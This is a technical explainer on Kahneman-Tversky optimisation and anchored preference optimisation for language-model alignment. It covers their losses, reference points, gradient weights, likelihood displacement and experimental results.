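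A model that stays close to the dataset can repeat its errors, as one of the paper's sample outputs shows. The prompt asks how often the word "a" occurs in "a green double decker bus sitting on top of a parking lot". The correct answer is two, but the preferred response in UltraFeedback says three, and GPT-4 had given it 9 out of 10. The DPO model answered 11. The NCA model answered three, like the preferred response, and its answer received an 8.

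## Kahneman-Tversky optimisation: scoring each response against a moving baseline

NCA compares each response's probability with a fixed baseline, its probability under the reference model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses a baseline that moves during training, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from the reference. KTO also works without pairs of responses. Each training example contains a prompt, one response and a label of desirable or undesirable, which can come from a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives the loss from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses.

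### From monetary gambles to responses

Prospect theory explains why people often accept a sure sum that is smaller than the average payout of a gamble. In the version that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1992, the value of an outcome $t$ depends on its distance from a reference point $t_0$:

$$v(t)=\begin{cases}(t-t_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } t\ge t_0\\ -2.25\,(t_0-t)^{0.88} & \text{if } t<t_0\end{cases}$$

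The constants are medians from experiments with monetary gambles. The exponent produces diminishing sensitivity, so a gain of \$100 has a value of 57.5 but a gain of \$200 has a value of only 105.9. The factor of 2.25 produces loss aversion, so a loss of \$100 has a value of −129.5. A gamble with an 80% chance of winning \$100 and a 20% chance of losing \$100 pays \$60 on average, but its value in the formula is about 20, the same as a sure gain of \$30.

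The full theory also includes a weighting function that describes how people misjudge probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave it out because people never see the full probability distribution of a language model. They keep the value function but apply it to the log-ratio of a response instead of dollars. They also replace the power curve, which is numerically unstable in training, with the sigmoid.

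Like the power curve, the sigmoid is steepest at the reference value and flattens on both sides. But the sigmoid levels off, while the power curve keeps rising without limit. The power curve is still 58% as steep at a gain of \$100 as at a gain of \$1, whereas the sigmoid's slope ten units from its centre is 0.02% of its maximum. This difference matters for displaced responses because the slope determines how strongly KTO pushes.

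### The loss and its reference point

Ethayarajh and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of the implicit reward and apply it inside the sigmoid. With $r$ defined as before, as $\beta$ times the log-ratio, the loss for one example is

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(r-\beta z_0)\big] & \text{if the response is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta z_0-r)\big] & \text{if it is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

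$$z_0=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the average log-ratio of the responses that the model being trained would write to the prompt. It is zero before training and is never negative. This choice assumes that people judge a response against everything the model might have said. DPO fits the same scheme with a different reference point, the implicit reward of the rejected response.

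The positive constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ represent loss aversion in KTO. Prospect theory applies its factor of 2.25 to any outcome below the reference point, whereas KTO's constants depend on the label, so a desirable response has the same $\lambda_D$ above and below the anchor. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest, as later work, using a larger $\lambda_D$ below the anchor, which would give more weight to chosen responses that have lost probability. Both constants default to 1, which removes loss aversion.

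*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* gives an intuition for the role of the reference point $z_0$. If the model raises the reward of a desirable response in a blunt way, the KL divergence rises too and the loss doesn't improve, so the model has to learn what specifically makes the response good. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) derives KTO for a binary classifier whose reference probability is 0.5, a case that shows when this holds. Suppose training raises the probability of one outcome to 0.9. Its log-ratio is then 0.59 nats and the KL divergence is 0.37 nats, so the outcome lies only 0.22 nats above the reference point. This distance peaks at about 0.28 nats, when the probability is 0.78, then shrinks to zero as the probability approaches 1, because the KL divergence approaches the outcome's log-ratio.

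With long text, however, a response with a log probability of −250 still makes up a negligible share of the model's output after gaining 20 nats, so this gain alone barely moves $z_0$. The intuition applies only when the same update also raises the probability of many other responses. Even then, the rise in $z_0$ only offsets the gain in the response's score and doesn't push the model back toward the reference model, because KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient.

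### Estimating the reference point

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling many responses from the model at every step, which is slow. KTO uses a cheaper estimate based on the microbatch, the small group of $m$ examples that the hardware processes together. It pairs each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response. It then averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero:

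$$\hat z_0=\max\!\left(0,\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{i+1}\mid x_i)}\right),\qquad y_{m+1}=y_1$$

If four mismatched pairs have log-ratios of 6, −3, 4 and 1 nats, the estimate is 2 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, this puts the anchor at an implicit reward of 0.2 for all four examples. If the first log-ratio were −6, the average would be −1 and the anchor would be clamped to zero. The procedure requires an extra forward pass and a microbatch of at least two.

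Ethayarajh and colleagues use mismatched responses because people often picked the matched ones for being especially good or bad, which gives them unusually large rewards. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate, $\hat z_0$, is biased. The responses come from the dataset rather than from the model, and few of them answer the prompt they are paired with. Clamping the estimate at zero lowers its variance but biases it upward. The estimate may also be too low, because the model may learn to avoid an undesirable response whatever the prompt, which lowers the average. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias by comparing it to the way people judge against the examples they happen to remember.

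When displacement is widespread, training makes most responses in the dataset less likely, whether or not they are mismatched. The average is then negative, and the clamp holds the anchor at zero rather than letting it fall with the responses' likelihood.

If the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the responses that KTO treats as desirable, $\hat z_0$ quickly approaches zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues then advise setting it to zero instead of spending compute on estimating it, which puts the anchor at the same level as in NCA. They consider the estimate necessary when there was no fine-tuning, or when the fine-tuning data are not a subset of the KTO data.

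### How strongly KTO pushes at each level

Let $d=r-\beta z_0$ be the distance of a response from the anchor. The upward weight on a desirable response and the downward weight on an undesirable one are

$$a=\lambda_D\,\sigma(d_w)\big[1-\sigma(d_w)\big],\qquad b=\lambda_U\,\sigma(d_l)\big[1-\sigma(d_l)\big].$$

Both follow a symmetrical bell curve with a peak at the anchor. The table gives the upward weight for $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda_D=1$.

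| Log-ratio of the desirable response | $r$ | Upward weight, $z_0=0$ | Upward weight, $z_0=10$ nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| +40 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.045 |
| +20 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.197 |
| −20 | −2 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| −50 | −5 | 0.0066 | 0.0025 |
| −100 | −10 | 0.00005 | 0.00002 |

The weight is positive in every row, so KTO pushes a desirable response up whether it lies above or below the anchor, and $z_0$ only determines where the push is strongest. The anchor is therefore neither a floor that holds the response in place nor a target like NCA's $\ln 2$, beyond which the push reverses.

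*LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) supports the second point with a derivation. When both constants are 1 and the two kinds of data count equally, the lowest possible KTO loss is one minus the total variation distance between desirable and undesirable data. This distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. The loss would reach this minimum only if the sigmoid $\sigma(d)$ equalled 1 for every response more common among the desirable data and 0 for every response more common among the undesirable data. That requires infinite implicit rewards, positive or negative, so the loss has no finite optimum for either kind of response.

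For a preference pair with a common anchor and both constants at 1, the two branches add up to

$$L=1-\big[\sigma(d_w)-\sigma(d_l)\big].$$

With $z_0=0$ this is also the loss of APO-zero. It is 1 before training and falls below 1 whenever the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. In outcome A from the comparison with DPO, where $r_w=2$ and $r_l=-1$, the loss is 0.39. In outcome B, where $r_w=-2$ and $r_l=-5$, it is 0.89. KTO therefore gives outcome A a lower loss, whereas DPO gives both outcomes the same loss. But the loss in outcome B is still below its starting value even though the chosen response has lost 20 nats, so likelihood displacement is possible under KTO.

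At outcome B, the weights favour recovery, because the upward weight of 0.105 is about 16 times the downward weight of 0.0066. But the upward weight shrinks if the chosen response falls further. After a loss of 50 nats, it is less than 3% of the maximum, and the response competes for the same parameters with other examples that are still near the anchor. A larger $\lambda_D$ can't realistically make up for this, since restoring the full weight would take a factor of about 38. A smaller $\beta$ is more effective. At $\beta=0.01$, a response that has lost 50 nats still has 94% of the maximum weight if $z_0$ is zero.

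A rising anchor further reduces the weight on such a response. When $z_0$ rises from 0 to 10 nats, the weight on a response that has lost 20 nats falls from 0.105 to 0.045, because the anchor has moved further away from it. The weight on a response that has gained 20 nats increases, so training shifts towards desirable responses that have already become more likely.

### Mislabelled data and the conditions on the theorems

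Ethayarajh and colleagues present the shrinking gradient as a possible advantage. Human feedback contains many errors, and a response labelled desirable may have a very negative implicit reward because the label is wrong. KTO then largely ignores the response instead of fitting the error. They also note that KTO can ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn, and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more epochs as remedies.

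The implicit reward can't distinguish these cases. Every response starts with a reward of zero, however improbable it is, and reaches a very negative reward only after training has lowered its probability. A wrong label that conflicts with the rest of the data can cause this, but so can interference from a similar rejected response. In both cases, KTO stops learning from the response at the same distance from the anchor.

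The current revision of *KTO* changes the proofs and some of the wording of its theoretical results. For example, the result on fading holds if the gradient of the response's log probability stays bounded. Another theorem shows that two reward functions can imply the same preferences and the same best model but different human values in the sense of prospect theory. Maximising the likelihood of preferences therefore need not maximise those values. The theorem assumes that the reference point stays fixed when one reward function replaces the other.

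The theorem on contradictory feedback bears most directly on likelihood. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, $y_a$ and $y_b$, and a majority $p$ of people prefer $y_a$. The optimal DPO model multiplies the reference odds of $y_a$ against $y_b$ by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. With $p=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, that factor is about 58. If $y_b is more than 58 times as likely as $y_a$ under the reference model, it is still the more likely response under the DPO model, even though most people prefer $y_a$. By contrast, a KTO update always raises the probability of $y_a$ relative to $y_b$, provided that $\lambda_D=\lambda_U$.

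This conclusion applies to the direction of each update, not to where training ends. It also assumes only two possible responses, so a relative gain for $y_a$ is also an absolute gain. In a language model, both responses can lose probability to a third while $y_a$ gains relative to $y_b$, as happens in displacement.

### The original experiments

The main experiments compare KTO and DPO on Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion, using the public datasets HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and SHP. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against the responses that would have been the targets for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After SFT, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models.

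Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained Zephyr-SFT, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on UltraFeedback for one epoch. In the table below, GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems, TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, and AlpacaEval 2 measures win rate, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The average also includes MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the methods differed by less than two points.

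| Method | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 39.0 | 46.3 | 30.1 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 30.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| KTO, $z_0=0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 | 30.7 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO, log-sigmoid value | 42.5 | 43.2 | 30.6 | 36.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
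| KTO, linear value | 42.0 | 6.1 | 28.8 | 33.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, but five points lower than the SFT model on TydiQA. Setting the reference point $z_0$ to zero instead of estimating it lowered the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH. Zephyr-SFT had not been fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, and in such cases the advice is to estimate $z_0$. Even without the estimate, KTO scored 9.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, so most of its advantage there comes from something other than the moving baseline.

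The shape of the value function appears to matter more. The log-sigmoid version replaces $1-\sigma(\cdot)$ with $-\log\sigma(\cdot)$, so the upward push on a desirable response's likelihood grows as that likelihood falls. This should do more to keep the likelihood of chosen responses from falling, yet this version scored only slightly above DPO on GSM8K and slightly below it on BBH. The linear version pushes equally hard whatever the likelihood, and its BBH score collapsed. These results suggest that ignoring some difficult examples helps, at least on data as noisy as UltraFeedback. However, they come from a single model and mostly default settings. The experiments also report benchmark scores but not the likelihood of chosen responses, so they don't show that KTO scores higher because it keeps that likelihood up.

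Removing the reference model hurt KTO less than it hurt NCA. With $\lambda_D=1.75$, KTO without a reference scored 47.5 on GSM8K and 51.6 on BBH. Treating the reference as uniform turns the anchor into the average log probability of the model's own responses. The anchor therefore stays within the range of the scores, unlike NCA's anchor, which is fixed at zero.

Human judges, like the automatic ones, gave KTO a higher win rate than DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant with each method and had annotators compare its answers with the dataset's own on 214 prompts. KTO's answers won 72.9% of these comparisons and DPO's won 62.1%, a significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant. Training KTO on only one response per prompt removed 72% of the data, but its answers still won 63.1% of comparisons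 according to GPT-4.

KTO handled unbalanced data with little difficulty. For Llama-7B, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses and kept all the undesirable ones. With $\lambda_D$ raised to 13.33 to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full dataset. Most of the undesirable responses no longer had a preferred counterpart, so KTO can't have depended on preference pairs implicitly left in the data.

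Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by KTO. No other method in the comparison did as well without SFT as with it. DPO without SFT made responses much longer, and the models rambled or invented whole conversations. In a separate test, KTO on desirable examples alone gave results close to SFT when $\beta$ was 0.01. This is because the upward weight stays near 0.25 for most responses when $\beta$ is so small, which makes the gradient almost a scaled copy of the SFT gradient.

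### The learning-rate warning

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the results depend more on the learning rate, the size of each training step, than on any other setting. They warn that if the learning rate is too high, the implicit rewards of both desirable and undesirable examples will decline. Ideally, the rewards of undesirable examples should fall while those of desirable examples stay flat or rise. If the reference model has already been fine-tuned or preference-trained, a flat average reward for desirable examples may be the best available result.

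KTO can produce the same falling chosen likelihood as DPO. The warning is practical advice without likelihood measurements, so it doesn't show how large or how common the fall is. Judging by the weights, one possible mechanism is that a large step lowers the likelihood of many chosen responses at once through the shared parameters, and those that end up far below the anchor then get too little weight to recover.

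This warning is harder to follow because KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times as high as DPO's. For a model with eight billion parameters, the recommended starting rate with the AdamW optimiser is $5\times10^{-6}$, compared with a DPO default of $5\times10^{-7}$. The original comparisons mostly used the DPO rate for both methods, so tuning could improve KTO's results. But developers who raise the rate should plot $r_w$ and $r_l$ separately, not just the margin.

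A $\beta$ of 0.1 works well in most cases. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 0.01 to 0.10 when the model has already learned from the same data, and 0.10 to 0.50 when the reference model is already strong. For $n_D$ desirable and $n_U$ undesirable examples, they recommend

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\le\frac32.$$

With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and $\lambda_U=1$, the rule gives a $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. It puts more weight on producing good responses than on avoiding bad ones, the reverse of human loss aversion. A ratio below 1 may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output. The interval is only a rough guide. On Zephyr-SFT with balanced data, raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 1.33 reduced the BBH score from 52.6 to 45.4, although HumanEval improved from 30.9 to 32.8.

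### Later work on the reference point

Several later papers question KTO's fading gradient or the baseline estimate it depends on. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) reports that KTO's performance degraded in its experiments, and suggests that updates on early data can lower the likelihood of chosen responses that appear later in the epoch. By the time the model reaches them, these responses may lie so far below $z_0$ that the sigmoid has almost no slope. Log-sigmoid losses such as NCA avoid this because they flatten on only one side. This explanation is a hypothesis, and it fits poorly with the original ablation, in which the log-sigmoid version of KTO did worse. Both findings could be right if the fading gradient helps on noisy data but hurts when the labels are reliable.

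*Safe at the Margins* (2025), a study of safety training for Singlish, found unstable rewards and gradients with KTO and proposes a variant called KTO-S. It attributes the instability to $z_0$, which may cause the loss to saturate at the wrong point. The bell curve makes this plausible, because an error in the estimate of $z_0$ changes the size of the gradient. For example, a desirable response with $r=2$ has an upward weight of 0.105 if the anchor is at zero and 0.25 if it is at 2.

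One way to reduce such noise is to average over more data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, define a single $z_0$ for the whole dataset and estimate it with a moving average. They compare KTO with their own method, which weights the steps of a model's reasoning. Their data consist of 4,830 positive and 2,143 negative answers to factual questions, with no preference pairs. KTO raised accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions, from 34.1% to 35.5% for Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 29.9% to 29.2% for Qwen3-4B. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, KTO raised it from 2.9% to 8.5%, while SFT reached 10.9%. Wang and colleagues don't compare different estimates of $z_0$, so we can't tell from these mixed results whether the smoother baseline helps.

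Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) compare baselines in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*. Their model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words across a whole text instead of writing from left to right. It has no exact log probabilities, so they use a lower bound. They replace $z_0$ with the average log-ratio of the ordinary, matched examples in the batch. In three settings, this baseline raised the win rate against the original model by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points compared with a baseline of zero. The smallest gain was from 60.6% to 65.9%.

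The batch average keeps the examples near the steep part of the sigmoid but removes the anchor. It isn't clamped at zero, so if every response in the batch loses 20 nats, the average also falls by 20 nats, and the loss and its weights don't change. KTO with this baseline therefore scores responses only against each other. For a batch of one chosen and one rejected response, the loss depends only on the reward margin, as in DPO. The higher win rate is therefore no reason to expect a higher chosen likelihood.

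In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) instead move the zero of the log-ratio by regularly copying the trained model's weights into the reference model, with a delay of one step. They also limit each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it enters the loss. They motivate both changes with prospect theory's probability weighting, which KTO left out, but concede that the theory, developed for monetary gambles, may not carry over to text.

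They tested the changes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO, KTO and a reinforcement learning method. Training on fresh responses from the model gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed dataset. With the two changes, training on the fixed dataset matched training on fresh responses, and the updates to the reference model accounted for most of the improvement. Training on the quarter of responses with the lowest average token probability under the initial model led to significantly worse performance.

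Frequent updates to the reference also stop the weight on a chosen response from shrinking as its likelihood falls. If the reference is only one step old, every log-ratio is close to zero, so even a chosen response that has lost 50 nats since the start of training receives nearly the maximum weight. But the loss then measures only the small change since the latest reference, not the total decline over thousands of steps.

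All these variants assume that a response with a desirable label should gain probability. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models*, check this against the exact solution of the RLHF problem, which raises a response's probability only if its score exceeds $\beta\log Z(x)$. This threshold differs from prompt to prompt and nobody can compute it, so they approximate it with a single threshold for all prompts, typically the median score in the data. Images scoring above it count as positive and those below it as negative, and images further from it carry more weight in the loss.

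The method improved preference scores for several image generators, but a single threshold can't account for prompts on which most outputs are good or most are bad. KTO on preference pairs uses no threshold. Ethayarajh and colleagues label every chosen response as desirable and every rejected one as undesirable, an assumption they call naive. Like the pairwise NCA loss, KTO with these labels therefore pushes up the probability of a chosen response even when it is mediocre and the ideal model would make it less probable.

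## Anchored preference optimisation: choosing the direction of change

Anchored preference optimisation (APO) lets the developer choose whether training raises or lowers the likelihood of the chosen responses. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it as a family of losses in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* and focused on two. APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers the likelihood of both, and is meant for data whose chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes.

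### A better answer is not always a good one

A preference label shows which of two answers is better, but not whether the better one improves on the model's usual output. In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the chosen responses in a dataset tend to score 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, while the model usually writes answers that score 9. Although every label is correct, making the chosen responses more likely may make the model worse. The same responses would be good training examples for a model whose answers usually score 5.

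The exact solution of the RLHF problem leads to the same conclusion. It gives each response the implicit reward $R-\beta\log Z(x)$. Suppose $\beta=1$, one mark equals one unit of reward, and the chosen and rejected responses score 8 and 6. If nearly all of the model's answers score 9, then $\log Z(x)$ is about 9 and the ideal implicit rewards are about −1 and −3, so both responses should lose probability. If nearly all of the model's answers score 5, the ideal rewards are about +3 and +1, and both should gain probability. The margin is 2 in either case, so the preference pair alone doesn't determine whether the probabilities should rise or fall.

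DPO doesn't fix the direction of change either. Its inventors describe the gradient as raising the chosen likelihood and lowering the rejected one, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out that this is only one of three possible outcomes. Both likelihoods can also rise, with the chosen one rising more, or both can fall, with the rejected one falling more. APO-zero is designed to raise the chosen likelihood and lower the rejected one, and APO-down to lower both. Neither is designed to raise both, although ideally both would rise when the model is weaker than the data.

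Strong models are often trained on preference data written by weaker ones. By D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' count, about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of model answers. That ranking compares models rather than individual responses, and a weaker model's best answer can beat a stronger model's usual one, so the share of chosen responses that are worse than Llama's own answers could be well below 80%.

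### APO-zero and its identity with KTO

The APO-zero loss is

$$L_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l).$$

Let $\delta(x)=\sigma(x)\,[1-\sigma(x)]$, the same bell curve as in KTO's weights, with its peak of 0.25 at $x=0$. The upward weight on the chosen response and the downward weight on the rejected one are

$$a=\delta(r_w),\qquad b=\delta(r_l).$$

In the gradient, each response now has its own coefficient, whereas DPO multiplies both by the same one:

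$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{zero}}=-\beta\,\big[\delta(r_w)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\delta(r_l)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

With $z_0=0$ and $\lambda_D=\lambda_U=1$, KTO's loss on a pair is $1-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)$, which equals $1+L_{\text{zero}}$. The constant 1 doesn't affect the gradient, and Vu and colleagues include it in their formula for APO-zero. Setting both $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to another value $\lambda$ multiplies the whole loss by $\lambda$, which changes only the size of the gradient.

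APO-zero therefore has the same limits as KTO with a zero anchor, among them that the gradient on a response shrinks as its likelihood moves far from its value under the reference model. D'Oosterlinck et al. and Ethayarajh et al. both present this shrinking as an advantage.

The identity holds for the loss over a whole dataset, but two training runs can still differ. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tested an unpaired APO-zero, which splits each pair into two separate examples and is KTO with the KL term fixed at zero. Ordinary KTO took 40% to 54% longer to train on the same data because it has to estimate that term, and neither version scored better on every dataset.

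Splitting the pairs made more difference than you would expect from the algebra. On one dataset, the best gain on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, was 7.65 points with paired APO-zero and 1.40 with the unpaired version. This may be because a chosen response and its rejected counterpart no longer enter the same update, so the shared parts of their gradients don't cancel. Some of the gap could also be due to chance differences between single training runs.

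### How APO-down treats the chosen response

The APO-down loss combines a penalty on the chosen response with a reward for a wide margin:

$$L_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

Because $r_w$ appears in both terms, its upward weight is a difference:

$$a=\delta(r_w-r_l)-\delta(r_w),\qquad b=\delta(r_w-r_l)$$

Before training, both rewards are zero, so $a=0.25-0.25=0$ and $b=0.25$. The first step therefore pushes the rejected response down and does not directly push the chosen one. As the rejected response falls, the margin grows and $\delta(r_w-r_l)$ shrinks. If $r_w$ is still near zero, $\delta(r_w)$ stays near 0.25, so the upward weight $a$ becomes negative. It is −0.015 at a margin of 0.5, −0.053 at a margin of 1 and −0.205 at a margin of 3.

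The table compares the weights at several points, including the two outcomes from the comparison with DPO.

| | $r_w$ | $r_l$ | DPO, $a=b$ | APO-zero, $a$ | APO-zero, $b$ | APO-down, $a$ | APO-down, $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Only the rejected response has fallen | 0 | −3 | 0.047 | 0.250 | 0.045 | −0.205 | 0.045 |
| Outcome A | 2 | −1 | 0.047 | 0.105 | 0.197 | −0.060 | 0.045 |
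| Outcome B | −2 | −5 | 0.047 | 0.105 | 0.007 | −0.060 | 0.045 |
| Both far down, small margin | −4 | −5 | 0.269 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.179 | 0.197 |

When the likelihood of the chosen response hasn't changed, the two APO losses are equal. With $r_w=0$ and $r_l=-3$, each is −0.45, down from zero before training. They differ in the direction they push the chosen response's likelihood. APO-zero gives outcome A a loss of −0.61 and outcome B a loss of −0.11. APO-down reverses the order, with −0.07 for outcome A and −0.83 for outcome B. APO-down therefore favours outcome B, which a DPO user would regard as likelihood displacement.

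The last row of the table is less intuitive, because there APO-down raises the likelihood of the chosen response, about ten times as strongly as APO-zero does. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write that both variants specify explicitly whether each likelihood should rise or fall. For APO-down, this is true of the separate terms but not of their sum. One term always lowers the chosen likelihood and the other always widens the margin, so whether the chosen likelihood rises or falls depends on which term has the steeper slope.

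The point of balance has a simple form. Once the rejected response has lost probability, the push on the chosen response is zero at

$$r_w=\tfrac12\,r_l.$$

The loss pushes the chosen response down when its reward is above this level and up when it is below. If the rejected response has lost 50 nats, the chosen one is in balance after losing 25, which makes it about 72 billion times less probable than before. The balance point for $r_w$ keeps falling, half as fast as $r_l$, because the loss never stops pushing the rejected response down. The loss approaches its lower bound of −1 only as both rewards go to minus infinity.

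APO therefore lets a developer choose whether the likelihood of the chosen response rises or falls, but not how far it moves. In the example with marks out of ten, the ideal rewards were −1 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one. When the rewards reach those values, APO-down still pushes the chosen response down with a weight of 0.092, and APO-zero pushes it up with a weight of 0.197. How far the responses move in practice depends on $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of epochs. APO-down also does not control which responses gain the probability that the pair loses, and it improves the model only if better answers gain it.

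The choice of variant also applies to a whole dataset, although a real dataset may contain chosen responses both better and worse than the model's own. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest choosing a variant for each pair, using an existing reward model to score the pairs before training. This would also require scoring some of the model's own answers, because comparing the chosen and rejected responses gives only the margin between them.

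### Other members of the family

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count any loss as APO if it favours a higher reward for the chosen response than for the rejected one and also constrains either reward. NCA fits this definition, and so does DPO with an added likelihood term.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* provides an example of the latter. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes that people and models communicate through newly coined words, and trains models to use such words. In early experiments with preference training, both responses lost probability and the generated text degenerated. The remedy was a variant called APO-up, which in the notation used here is

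$$L_{\text{up}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)-\log\sigma(r_w).$$

The added term contributes $\sigma(-r_w)$ to the upward weight, so

$$a=\sigma(r_l-r_w)+\sigma(-r_w),\qquad b=\sigma(r_l-r_w).$$

The upward weight always exceeds the downward one. Before training they are 1.0 and 0.5, and in outcome B they are 0.93 and 0.05. The added push grows as the chosen response's probability falls, unlike the push from APO-zero, so it suits a case where both responses are losing probability. According to the paper, the switch greatly improved training stability, but this is a brief practical observation, not a controlled comparison of likelihoods.

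Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, changed APO-zero in a different way. They argue that its sigmoid keeps producing updates for responses that the model already handles well, which wastes computation on small models. They replace it with a hinge, a straight line that becomes flat at a set level. Apart from scaling, their loss is

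$$L_{\text{hinge}}=\max(0,\,1-r_w)+\max(0,\,1+r_l).$$

With the hinge, a chosen response keeps its full upward weight however far it falls, so the push on displaced responses no longer fades. But the hinge can also remove the anchor, because as long as $r_w$ is below 1 and $r_l$ is above −1, the loss equals $2-(r_w-r_l)$ and depends only on the margin. Yao and colleagues report that at $\beta=0.1$ most examples stayed on the sloping part of the hinge throughout training. Their loss therefore acted mostly as a pairwise loss with constant weights in those runs. Their model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, had an AlpacaEval win rate about two percentage points higher with the hinge than with APO-zero, but the standard deviation of each result was about 1.7 points.

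### The paired form of KTO

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also write KTO as a loss on pairs, with the KL divergence as the anchor:

$$L_{\text{KTO-pair}}=-\sigma(r_w-\beta\,\mathrm{KL})-\sigma(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}-r_l)$$

They argue that because the KL term can't be negative, the loss pushes the chosen reward to be positive, while the rejected reward can have either sign. This is correct if training raises the chosen reward above the anchor, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, but the loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

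The weights are the same as in ordinary KTO, so the loss pushes the chosen response's probability up whatever the anchor's value. For a response that has lost probability, a positive anchor only weakens this push.

Paired KTO encourages a positive chosen reward but doesn't ensure one, because the loss can also improve while the chosen reward is negative. Before training, the loss is −1. If $r_w$ falls to −1 and $r_l$ to −5, with the anchor at 1, the loss improves to $-\sigma(-2)-\sigma(6)=-1.12$, even though the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less probable. For any value of the anchor, the loss is below −1 whenever $r_w$ exceeds $r_l$.

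D'Oosterlinck and colleagues use the claim to explain why KTO didn't need supervised fine-tuning in the experiments by Ethayarajh and colleagues, while DPO benefited from it. Fine-tuning raises the likelihood of the chosen responses, and according to D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, KTO does this itself. The explanation is plausible, since KTO's upward weight can exceed its downward weight and DPO's can't. But given the learning-rate warning by Ethayarajh and colleagues, KTO pushes the likelihood upwards without guaranteeing that it rises.

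### Rewards on held-out pairs

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with APO-zero, APO-down and DPO on four datasets built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The datasets differ in who wrote the responses, and so in how probable the responses were at the start of training. Each run lasted 18 epochs, with $\beta=0.1$ and a learning rate that declined from $2\times10^{-7}$ to zero. The researchers tracked the log probabilities and implicit rewards of 100 held-out pairs from each dataset.

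| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Likelihood before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy judge | the better of two Llama answers | the worse of the two | both high |
| Off-policy judge | the better of two answers from other models | the worse of the two | both low |
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's light revision of the rejected answer | a Llama answer | chosen low, rejected high |
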